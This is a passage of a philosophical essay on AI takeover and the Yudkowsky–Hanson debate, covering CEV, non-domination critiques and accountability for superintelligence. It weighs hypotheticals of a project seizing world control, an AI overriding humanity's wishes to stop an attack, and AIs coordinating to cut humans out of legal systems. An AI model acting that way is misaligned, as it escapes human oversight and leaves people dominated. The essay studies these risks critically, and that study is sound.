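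The judge would have a hard job, which Yudkowsky compared to that of someone from 1800 who is shown the United States in 2000. Many people in 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and their horror would have been a bad reason to prevent that future. A judge who feels the same horror has to decide whether humanity has made moral progress or the AI has made a mistake.

The programmers must still decide whose wishes count at the start. Yudkowsky would include the billions of people now alive and let them decide later whether to admit chimpanzees, which leaves chimpanzees dependent on human goodwill. Infants are also a problem, because a baby has no wish to become an adult, and he didn't want an AI to extrapolate a baby's mind into something other than an adult. He therefore preferred a collective process to one that granted each person a separate wish. He argued that a collective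 process can vote to become an individual one, but sealed-off individuals couldn't change the rules that separate them.

The proposal could let a majority do terrible things to a minority. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind on reflection. The other 80% could vote to leave the 20% out of the process, or allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture innocent beings. He called this "a real possibility" and still refused to write in a bill of rights, since that would impose his own list on everyone. His refusal is consistent, but it is the hardest part of the proposal to accept, because most people would think it worse to permit the torture than to have a programmer forbid it. The Last Judge could only reject the whole outcome, not remove the rule permitting torture.

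He accepted that the choice of starting point could shape everything that followed, and wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

### Better rules and no meddling gods

Whether the wishes are spoken or extrapolated, a far stronger agent is arranging people's lives for them. In *Free to Optimize*, one of the Fun Theory posts, Yudkowsky asked how much of this help a person could receive before their own choices stopped mattering. He started from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. He had once thought the principle was just about respecting the past, but then learned that its purpose is to make the law predictable so that people can plan their lives around it.

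His main example is an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her $250. On one view she made 99.975% of the money herself. But if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million, so her work made no difference to the total. If e is what she earns, she ends up with

- max(e, $1,000,000) under this policy, which is the same for every e up to a million.
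- e + $1,000,000 if the AI gives her a million whatever she does.

In the second case she finishes with $1,999,750. The AI has given her 4,000 times as much money, yet it controls her life less, because every dollar she earns adds a dollar to the total. Help can therefore take away someone's freedom without forbidding anything. This is also a problem for a holder who promises only to guarantee a minimum, since a guarantee adjusted exactly to each person's efforts cancels those efforts for anyone below the minimum.

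Yudkowsky suggested giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use. People build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by asking for exceptions to it. Someone with unlimited power could similarly change the background conditions of life, perhaps so that people no longer grew weak with age, and otherwise not intervene. He offered this as a minimum that any other solution should match, not necessarily as the best one.

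A commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that the rules could be simple. Many of the things people want protection from, such as cruelty or fraud, are easy for humans to recognise but very hard to define in terms of physics. Applying rules against them might take something intelligent, which would bring the meddling god back. According to another comment in the thread, people can predict a human judge fairly well, even though a judge's thinking is complex, because they think in similar ways. That helps only if whatever applies the rules thinks like a human. The proposal therefore seems better suited to changes such as ending disease than to protecting people from one another.

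Setting rules also requires someone to write them. In the comments on "Not Taking Over the World", PK proposed a market of states, each with its own constitution and with land and resources proportional to its population. People could live in any state that accepted them, and a few universal rules would protect their right to leave. This answers part of Billy Brown's objection, because traditionalists could have their own state. But another commenter noticed that if a state could punish people only by expelling them, they could break its rules and then leave. Whoever wrote the universal rules would also be deciding how far parents could bind their children, or communities their members. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would choose a small set of background rules much like those in the later post, but he kept them out of the initial design, partly because they would be hard to reverse.

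### What makes a single life worth living

Good rules leave people free to live as they like, but they don't specify what kind of life would be good. Yudkowsky took up that question in Fun Theory. Even if the holder creates nobody new, he needs an answer to judge whether a change to existing lives would be an improvement.

Yudkowsky advised imagining an ordinary day ten years later, rather than the moment when someone hears good news, such as that they never have to work again. By that standard an easy life looks much less attractive, since a game has to be enjoyable to play as well as to win. He wanted to remove tedious work to make room for better challenges, and thought people would have to keep growing more intelligent or eventually run out of new things to learn.

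Several of the posts give reasons against simply granting wishes. More options can make people less satisfied with what they choose, and people who are constantly offered tempting ways to ruin themselves need self-control all their lives. People may also lose something if superintelligences live among them and do everything important. Yudkowsky's example was Narnia, where he thought the lion Aslan reduced the four children to hangers-on in their own story.

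Fun Theory reflects Yudkowsky's own judgments about a good life, and some readers would happily take the easy version. He proposed to settle such disagreements by what people would want, on reflection, for themselves and others, which is also the standard behind CEV. So Fun Theory can suggest what a good future might contain, but by his own principles nobody should program it into an AI.

### Handing the power back

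A holder who distrusts his own answers could treat the power as temporary. *So you’ve taken over the world*, a post on Owen Cotton-Barratt's blog, *Strange Cities*, is addressed to the head of an AI project who has already seized control. He was a few weeks ahead of his rivals and crippled their research to avoid an estimated 25% chance that everyone would die. Then he built enough robots to control the world. The author says that something must have gone horribly wrong for this to happen, and uses it as a thought experiment about what to do next:

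- On the first day, the holder chooses a council of people he admires and gives it a short constitution. It takes charge after a month unless he changes the plan, so that the world's future doesn't depend on one person's health or sanity.
- In the first week, he intervenes as little as possible to reduce violent conflict, and speeds up medical research.
- In the first month, he guarantees important rights to people and organisations, sets up a better interim government and tells the world honestly what has happened.
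- In the first year, he gives everyone access to superhuman AI advice and starts serious research on how to advance AI further without losing control.

This is much more specific than Hanson's "no sudden moves", though it comes from the same instinct. It also deals with the risk, in his plan to take advice, that people may not dare to tell an all-powerful man the truth. The post recommends making some of them so secure that he couldn't destroy them even in anger. Long-term decisions should be reversible if, for example, a large majority later thinks they were mistaken.

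The plan is most fragile at the beginning. The holder picks the first council, and for a month he can cancel the transfer. If power has already corrupted him, he can find a reason to cancel. The author recognises that giving up power in a hurry risks serious mistakes, while each day of keeping it adds to the harm of having seized it. A deadline that the holder couldn't extend would guard against his corruption, but it would force him to hand over power even if the council had turned out badly.

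The plan also assumes that the AI will keep obeying while people deliberate. CEV requires its builders to get the initial process right before they start it, because they can't undo it afterward. In 2022 Yudkowsky judged that people could not build this kind of sovereign AI correctly on the first try, and after a hard takeoff they may not get a second.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urged a halt to the development of superintelligence. Unlike the null action, a halt would prevent anyone from getting the power. It would also require ordinary political power, because a single project that carried on could still build superintelligence.

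## Whether a benevolent use of the power is still a takeover

Someone who used unlimited power to end a few diseases and then gave it up could deny having taken over the world. Hanson might disagree, because people mean different things by the phrase. In the LessWrong discussion *What do you imagine, when you imagine "taking over the world"?*, one reader thought of Napoleon, who ruled an empire but might not have been able to stop a brother he had made king from carrying out a bad decision. Another thought of a veto over everything anyone does, which the holder can use any number of times. A third described a takeover with no conqueror, in which AI becomes cheaper and better than people at making decisions, people hand more and more of them over to it, and it eventually makes nearly all the decisions that steer civilisation.

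Three meanings matter in the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky:

- gaining power over everyone, so that nobody could stop you if you chose to interfere
- commanding people, by using that power to tell them what to do
- fixing the future, by making your own choice decide how things go from then on

Having power over people, commanding them, and determining the future don't have to go together. Someone who takes the null action has power over everyone but commands nobody. A programmer who launches an AI that answers to no one could determine the future and have no power the next day.

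In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) used "take over the world" for the position of power that his imaginary UberTool company hoped to reach. Three days later he called a dominant competitor "unfriendly", and Yudkowsky objected that such a competitor need not tell anyone what to do. Yudkowsky accepted that many possible goals would lead a mind in that position to behave badly, but not if it counted making people unhappy as a loss. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence.

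In November, Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that power and command are different. Hanson's December complaint in "Two Visions of Heritage" was about fixing the future in place, since he described an AI that would forever love whatever its makers told it to love. An AI could fix the future without giving orders, so Yudkowsky's November point doesn't answer that complaint.

### Whose choice it is

Yudkowsky's answer in *What I Think, If Not Why* was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the programmers choose only the procedure. Hanson replied in the comments that choosing a procedure was a choice too. In his example, a man can love Suzy, or kind and funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, or the one picked by a judging process that an AI designed. Each step takes the decision further from the man, but he still prefers that way of deciding. "But even very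 meta loves are loves," Hanson wrote. He allowed that an AI that considered what many people want might have a superior love, but he expected that many people wouldn't be grateful to live under it and would see the attempt to build it as an act of war against them.

Yudkowsky thought "love" was the wrong word because it suggests wanting a particular thing, the way he likes cookies. He had chosen everyone's reflective equilibrium as his attempt to be fair, not because he wanted it in that way. He wrote that someone who splits a pie into three shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie, even though splitting it shows that the person values fairness. He argued that, by Hanson's reasoning, one might as well call George Washington "a tyrant who wanted democracy".

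The pie reply deals well with the content of the choice. If choosing a fair procedure were just a private preference, the difference between a fair division and a theft would be a matter of taste, and hardly anyone believes that. Hanson had partly conceded this when he said that Yudkowsky's love might be superior.

The reply doesn't show who has the right to cut the pie. Suppose three people find a pie, and one takes it into another room and brings it back cut into equal thirds. The shares are fair, but the other two can still complain that he didn't ask them, particularly if one wanted to save the pie for tomorrow. They might also know of a fourth person with a claim to it. CEV has the same problem, since its programmers decide at the start whose wishes count.

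Secrecy makes this complaint stronger. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years might be difficult but was not unheard of. A builder could have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a dangerous design away from reckless rivals, but secrecy also hides the project from the people who would call it an act of war. In the thread under *What I Think, If Not Why*, one reader asked what the team would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals. Another reader thought that a programmer who cared enough to keep the secret might also care enough to kill someone to prevent a mistake.

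Another commenter suggested that CEV already met Hanson's objection, because the AI would shut itself down if too many people felt too strongly that it was attacking them. Yudkowsky intended something close to this, but the feelings that count are the ones people would have after extrapolation. Someone who objects today has no veto if the AI predicts that he would change his mind. His consent is only hypothetical, and people rarely let a stranger act on hypothetical consent when the stranger could have asked them.

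A commenter also objected to the Washington example, pointing out that Washington had played a decisive part in a violent war of secession and in the unlawful replacement of the Articles of Confederation, and had then personally crushed a rebellion of farmers. This shows that people can found a democracy by force, against the will of some who have to live in it, though it doesn't make Washington a tyrant. He also gave up his offices, and his successors could undo what he had done, whereas an AI would still be there after the founders of its project stepped down.

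Phil Goetz, another commenter, disagreed that CEV leaves people free to develop their values. He argued that its whole point was to restrict how values develop, since anyone who didn't want to do that could go home and watch television. He preferred to let populations with different values keep competing, because he thought competition had been good at producing values so far. He also asked whether CEV could ever decide to abandon itself. On Yudkowsky's 2004 account it could, because people might choose to replace it, so it fixes less of the future than Goetz feared. The competition he preferred can also settle the future just as firmly, though nobody chooses the result.

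Some people might object to having an AI work out the answer at all. Families, congregations and parliaments settle questions by arguing, and many of their members would miss the arguing if an AI could predict the outcome. CEV could let them keep arguing, if that is what they would want on reflection. But traditional communities might also need protection from richer and faster-changing neighbours, and an AI strong enough to protect all of them would have power over everyone.

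### A kind master

According to republicanism, an old tradition in political philosophy, having power over everyone is already an injury to them. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can interfere at will and nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them.

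*Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies this view to AI, gives the example of a slave who is unfree because his kind master could interfere with him at any moment, even if he never does. Some interference, however, leaves people free. Taking a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro spoils her plans but doesn't dominate her, and an alcoholic may be grateful to someone who locks up his drink.

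The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's theory against the whole project of Friendly AI. He started from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replied that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if it has to justify itself to them and they can overthrow it if it fails to. People would still depend on the goodwill of an AI that consulted them and listened carefully if it could defeat any attempt to stop it. They would probably try to please it in case its goodwill ran out.

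This objection applies to CEV even though its purpose is to serve what people want. Pettit's test concerns people's interests as they judge them now, while CEV acts on judgments they haven't yet made. Someone who dislikes the outcome can't appeal, since the AI has already concluded that he would agree if he knew more. The programmers can't appeal on his behalf either, because Yudkowsky forbade them to steer the outcome.

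Yudkowsky offered another defence in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he compared the superintelligence he hoped for, once it had faded into the background, to the silent laws of nature. He said it would be unjust to call this a God ruling over everybody, unless the fact that humans age and die is a malevolent God. A republican would answer that ageing limits people but doesn't dominate them, because it isn't an agent whose will they depend on. The comparison therefore works only if the AI, like a law of nature, can't choose to act differently.

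Yudkowsky did want the AI's values to be that stable. Sparrow considered an AI designed so that it could never want to act against humanity, and admitted that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He doubted that anyone could build it, or that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. He also warned that an AI with fixed motives might have a fixed idea of human interests that no longer matched what people wanted. The builders face a dilemma, because fixing the AI's values more firmly makes people depend less on its whims but more on a single choice the builders made.

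On the republican view, the null action doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question to Hanson, because a holder who does nothing still has everyone at his mercy. To avoid taking over the world, he would have to destroy the power or make himself unable to use it without other people's agreement. By this standard, a superintelligence that eventually folds up and vanishes, as Yudkowsky hopes a good one would, is better than one that stays in the background forever. But if another project could build the same thing, giving up the power would leave everyone at the mercy of the next holder.

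Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist, since God would be able to interfere whenever he liked and nobody could overthrow him. Luck thought that people who don't hope for this should give up the premise that we ought to want complete freedom. He imagined two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against them, and it stops the attack. Luck preferred the second, even though the AI dominates us in it. He also borrowed an argument from the philosopher Anca Gheaus that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of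 adequate care and intimacy.

Luck's example shows that something else can matter more than freedom from domination. It doesn't show that the domination is harmless, and he didn't claim it was. The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks, because children grow up and courts can remove them from a cruel home. The comparison with God has no counterpart to the people who would build the AI, and Hanson's charge was against them. Luck wasn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

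### Accepting power and seeking it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who shares Yudkowsky's concern about AI, examined the wish for control in his 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". He distinguished someone who would accept power if it came with no downsides or ethical problems from someone actively trying to become a dictator. He wrote that it can sound strange to say the first person is "seeking" power.

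The distinction between using power and obtaining it matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's question, in which Hanson is simply given the power. A real AI project has to obtain it, perhaps in secret and ahead of rivals who also think they would use it well. A good answer about how to use the power doesn't show that anyone should try to obtain it. Hanson's story of the ring, which he has to grab before somebody else does, is closer to the real case.

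Carlsmith also noticed that people who fear power-seeking AI can end up making criticisms that also apply to themselves. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, any sufficiently intelligent agent will want control over resources, so a hostile AI is bad because of its goals, not because it wants control. On this view, humans who want to fill the galaxies with happy life seek the same resources for a better purpose. Carlsmith was sympathetic to much of this. But he thought that seeing the world as agents competing for power makes it harder to remember why people distrust those who seek it, and why they have developed traditions of pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances.

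Yudkowsky gave an example of how a familiar argument for restraint can weaken. Ordinarily, you might decline the presidency because Lincoln would be wiser. If you and Lincoln could both use technology to become as wise as you liked, the main difference left between you would be your values, and most people trust their own. The argument for restraint is stronger than this suggests, because the builders have to act before they become any wiser.

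Even a purely defensive use of AI would require enormous power. Yudkowsky has argued that someone may have to use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, though he offered it as a rough measure of the power required and said he didn't advocate it. Carlsmith asked what else someone with that much power could do. A project that aimed only to prevent a disaster might not give anyone orders afterwards, but it would still have gained power over everyone.

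### Whether anyone could hold it to account

Societies usually supervise power they can't avoid. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) asked whether supervision could work for a superintelligence with a limited, constitutional role in government. He compared it with institutions such as central banks, where unelected experts hold great power. Legislators can see the inflation figures, question the bankers and change the bank's mandate. But each of these checks relies on people who can judge how well the bank is doing.

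Rost argued that this ability disappears when the supervised party is far more capable than its supervisors. A legislature might keep a legal right to overrule the AI but have no practical way to use it. The checks would also fail at the same time. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a committee that understands monetary policy. But if nobody can understand the AI's reasons, nobody can judge its answers or know when to punish it.

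He tested the arrangement on six counts, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, and found that it failed four of them in ways that better technology alone wouldn't fix. He thought better institutions might solve two of these failures, including the danger of relying on a single system. For non-domination, he concluded that philosophers need a new theory, because Pettit never had to say what it means to contest decisions by something that vastly outperforms you.

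Rost himself raised the obvious objection that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replied that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that central banks largely meet the one for accountability. This shows that the standards aren't impossible to meet, but it won't persuade someone who thinks good results are enough to justify power. Rost answered that citizens would still need an independent way to tell whether the results were good, and that the AI might be the only one able to judge whether citizens were measuring the right things.

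That answer is convincing for some uses of the power but not for others. People don't need to understand an AI's reasoning to notice that children have stopped dying of a disease. They would find it much harder to check whether the AI had correctly worked out what all of humanity would value after centuries of reflection. Rost suggested limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. The "emergency first aid" that Yudkowsky expected people to want from CEV would mostly fall within those areas, but the extrapolation that leads to it would not.

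Rost also mentioned the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who knows better therefore has the right to rule. The pie reply doesn't explain why Yudkowsky would have that right. He gave reasons to think his division would be fair, but a person can know the fairest way to divide a pie without having any authority over it.

Keeping the AI's role limited would be difficult even if it never broke a rule. A legislature that saw it do well in one area might sensibly give it another, and then a third. Voters could approve every step and still end up with very little left to decide. Rost thought any workable arrangement would probably need several AIs that check one another. But in a comment on 9 December 2008, Yudkowsky said that AIs able to inspect one another's code would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems. Several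 AIs would protect people only if at least some of them cared about people, so this arrangement would still need Friendly AI.

### Hanson's complaint about attention

Although Hanson had talked of war, he agreed that somebody should be working on plans for a ring of power, and he approved of Yudkowsky doing so. His only objection was that if enough people overestimated the chance of this scenario, it would take too much attention from other important ones. He compared it to global warming, which he thought was real and deserved attention but distracted people from other issues about the future.

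This conclusion is surprisingly mild for Hanson, who had written about a God to rule us all and an act of war. It leaves him and Yudkowsky disagreeing mainly about how likely it is that one project will decide everyone's future. Even a 1% chance would justify a good deal of work, and in 2008 very few people were doing any. Hanson's warning made more sense as advice about what to do if the idea became popular.

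The idea of superintelligence has since become much more popular. Rost reports that leaders of major AI laboratories now expect it within years, that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action to prevent its uncontrolled development, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. This counts against treating superintelligence as a remote possibility. It is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff by a single AI, which was the part Hanson thought unlikely. The competition among several major laboratories looks more like his picture of rival firms than like a small team that surprises the world, although one laboratory could still get far ahead of the others.

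Better evidence would be whether a laboratory's lead grows as its AI does more of the research, or whether rivals keep catching up by copying and hiring. If the lead grows, somebody may have to answer Yudkowsky's question of what one person should do with unlimited power. If rivals keep up, the likelier danger is a takeover that nobody leads, in which companies and governments hand decisions to AI one at a time because their competitors are doing the same. Yudkowsky's question is little help in that case, because nobody would have unlimited power.
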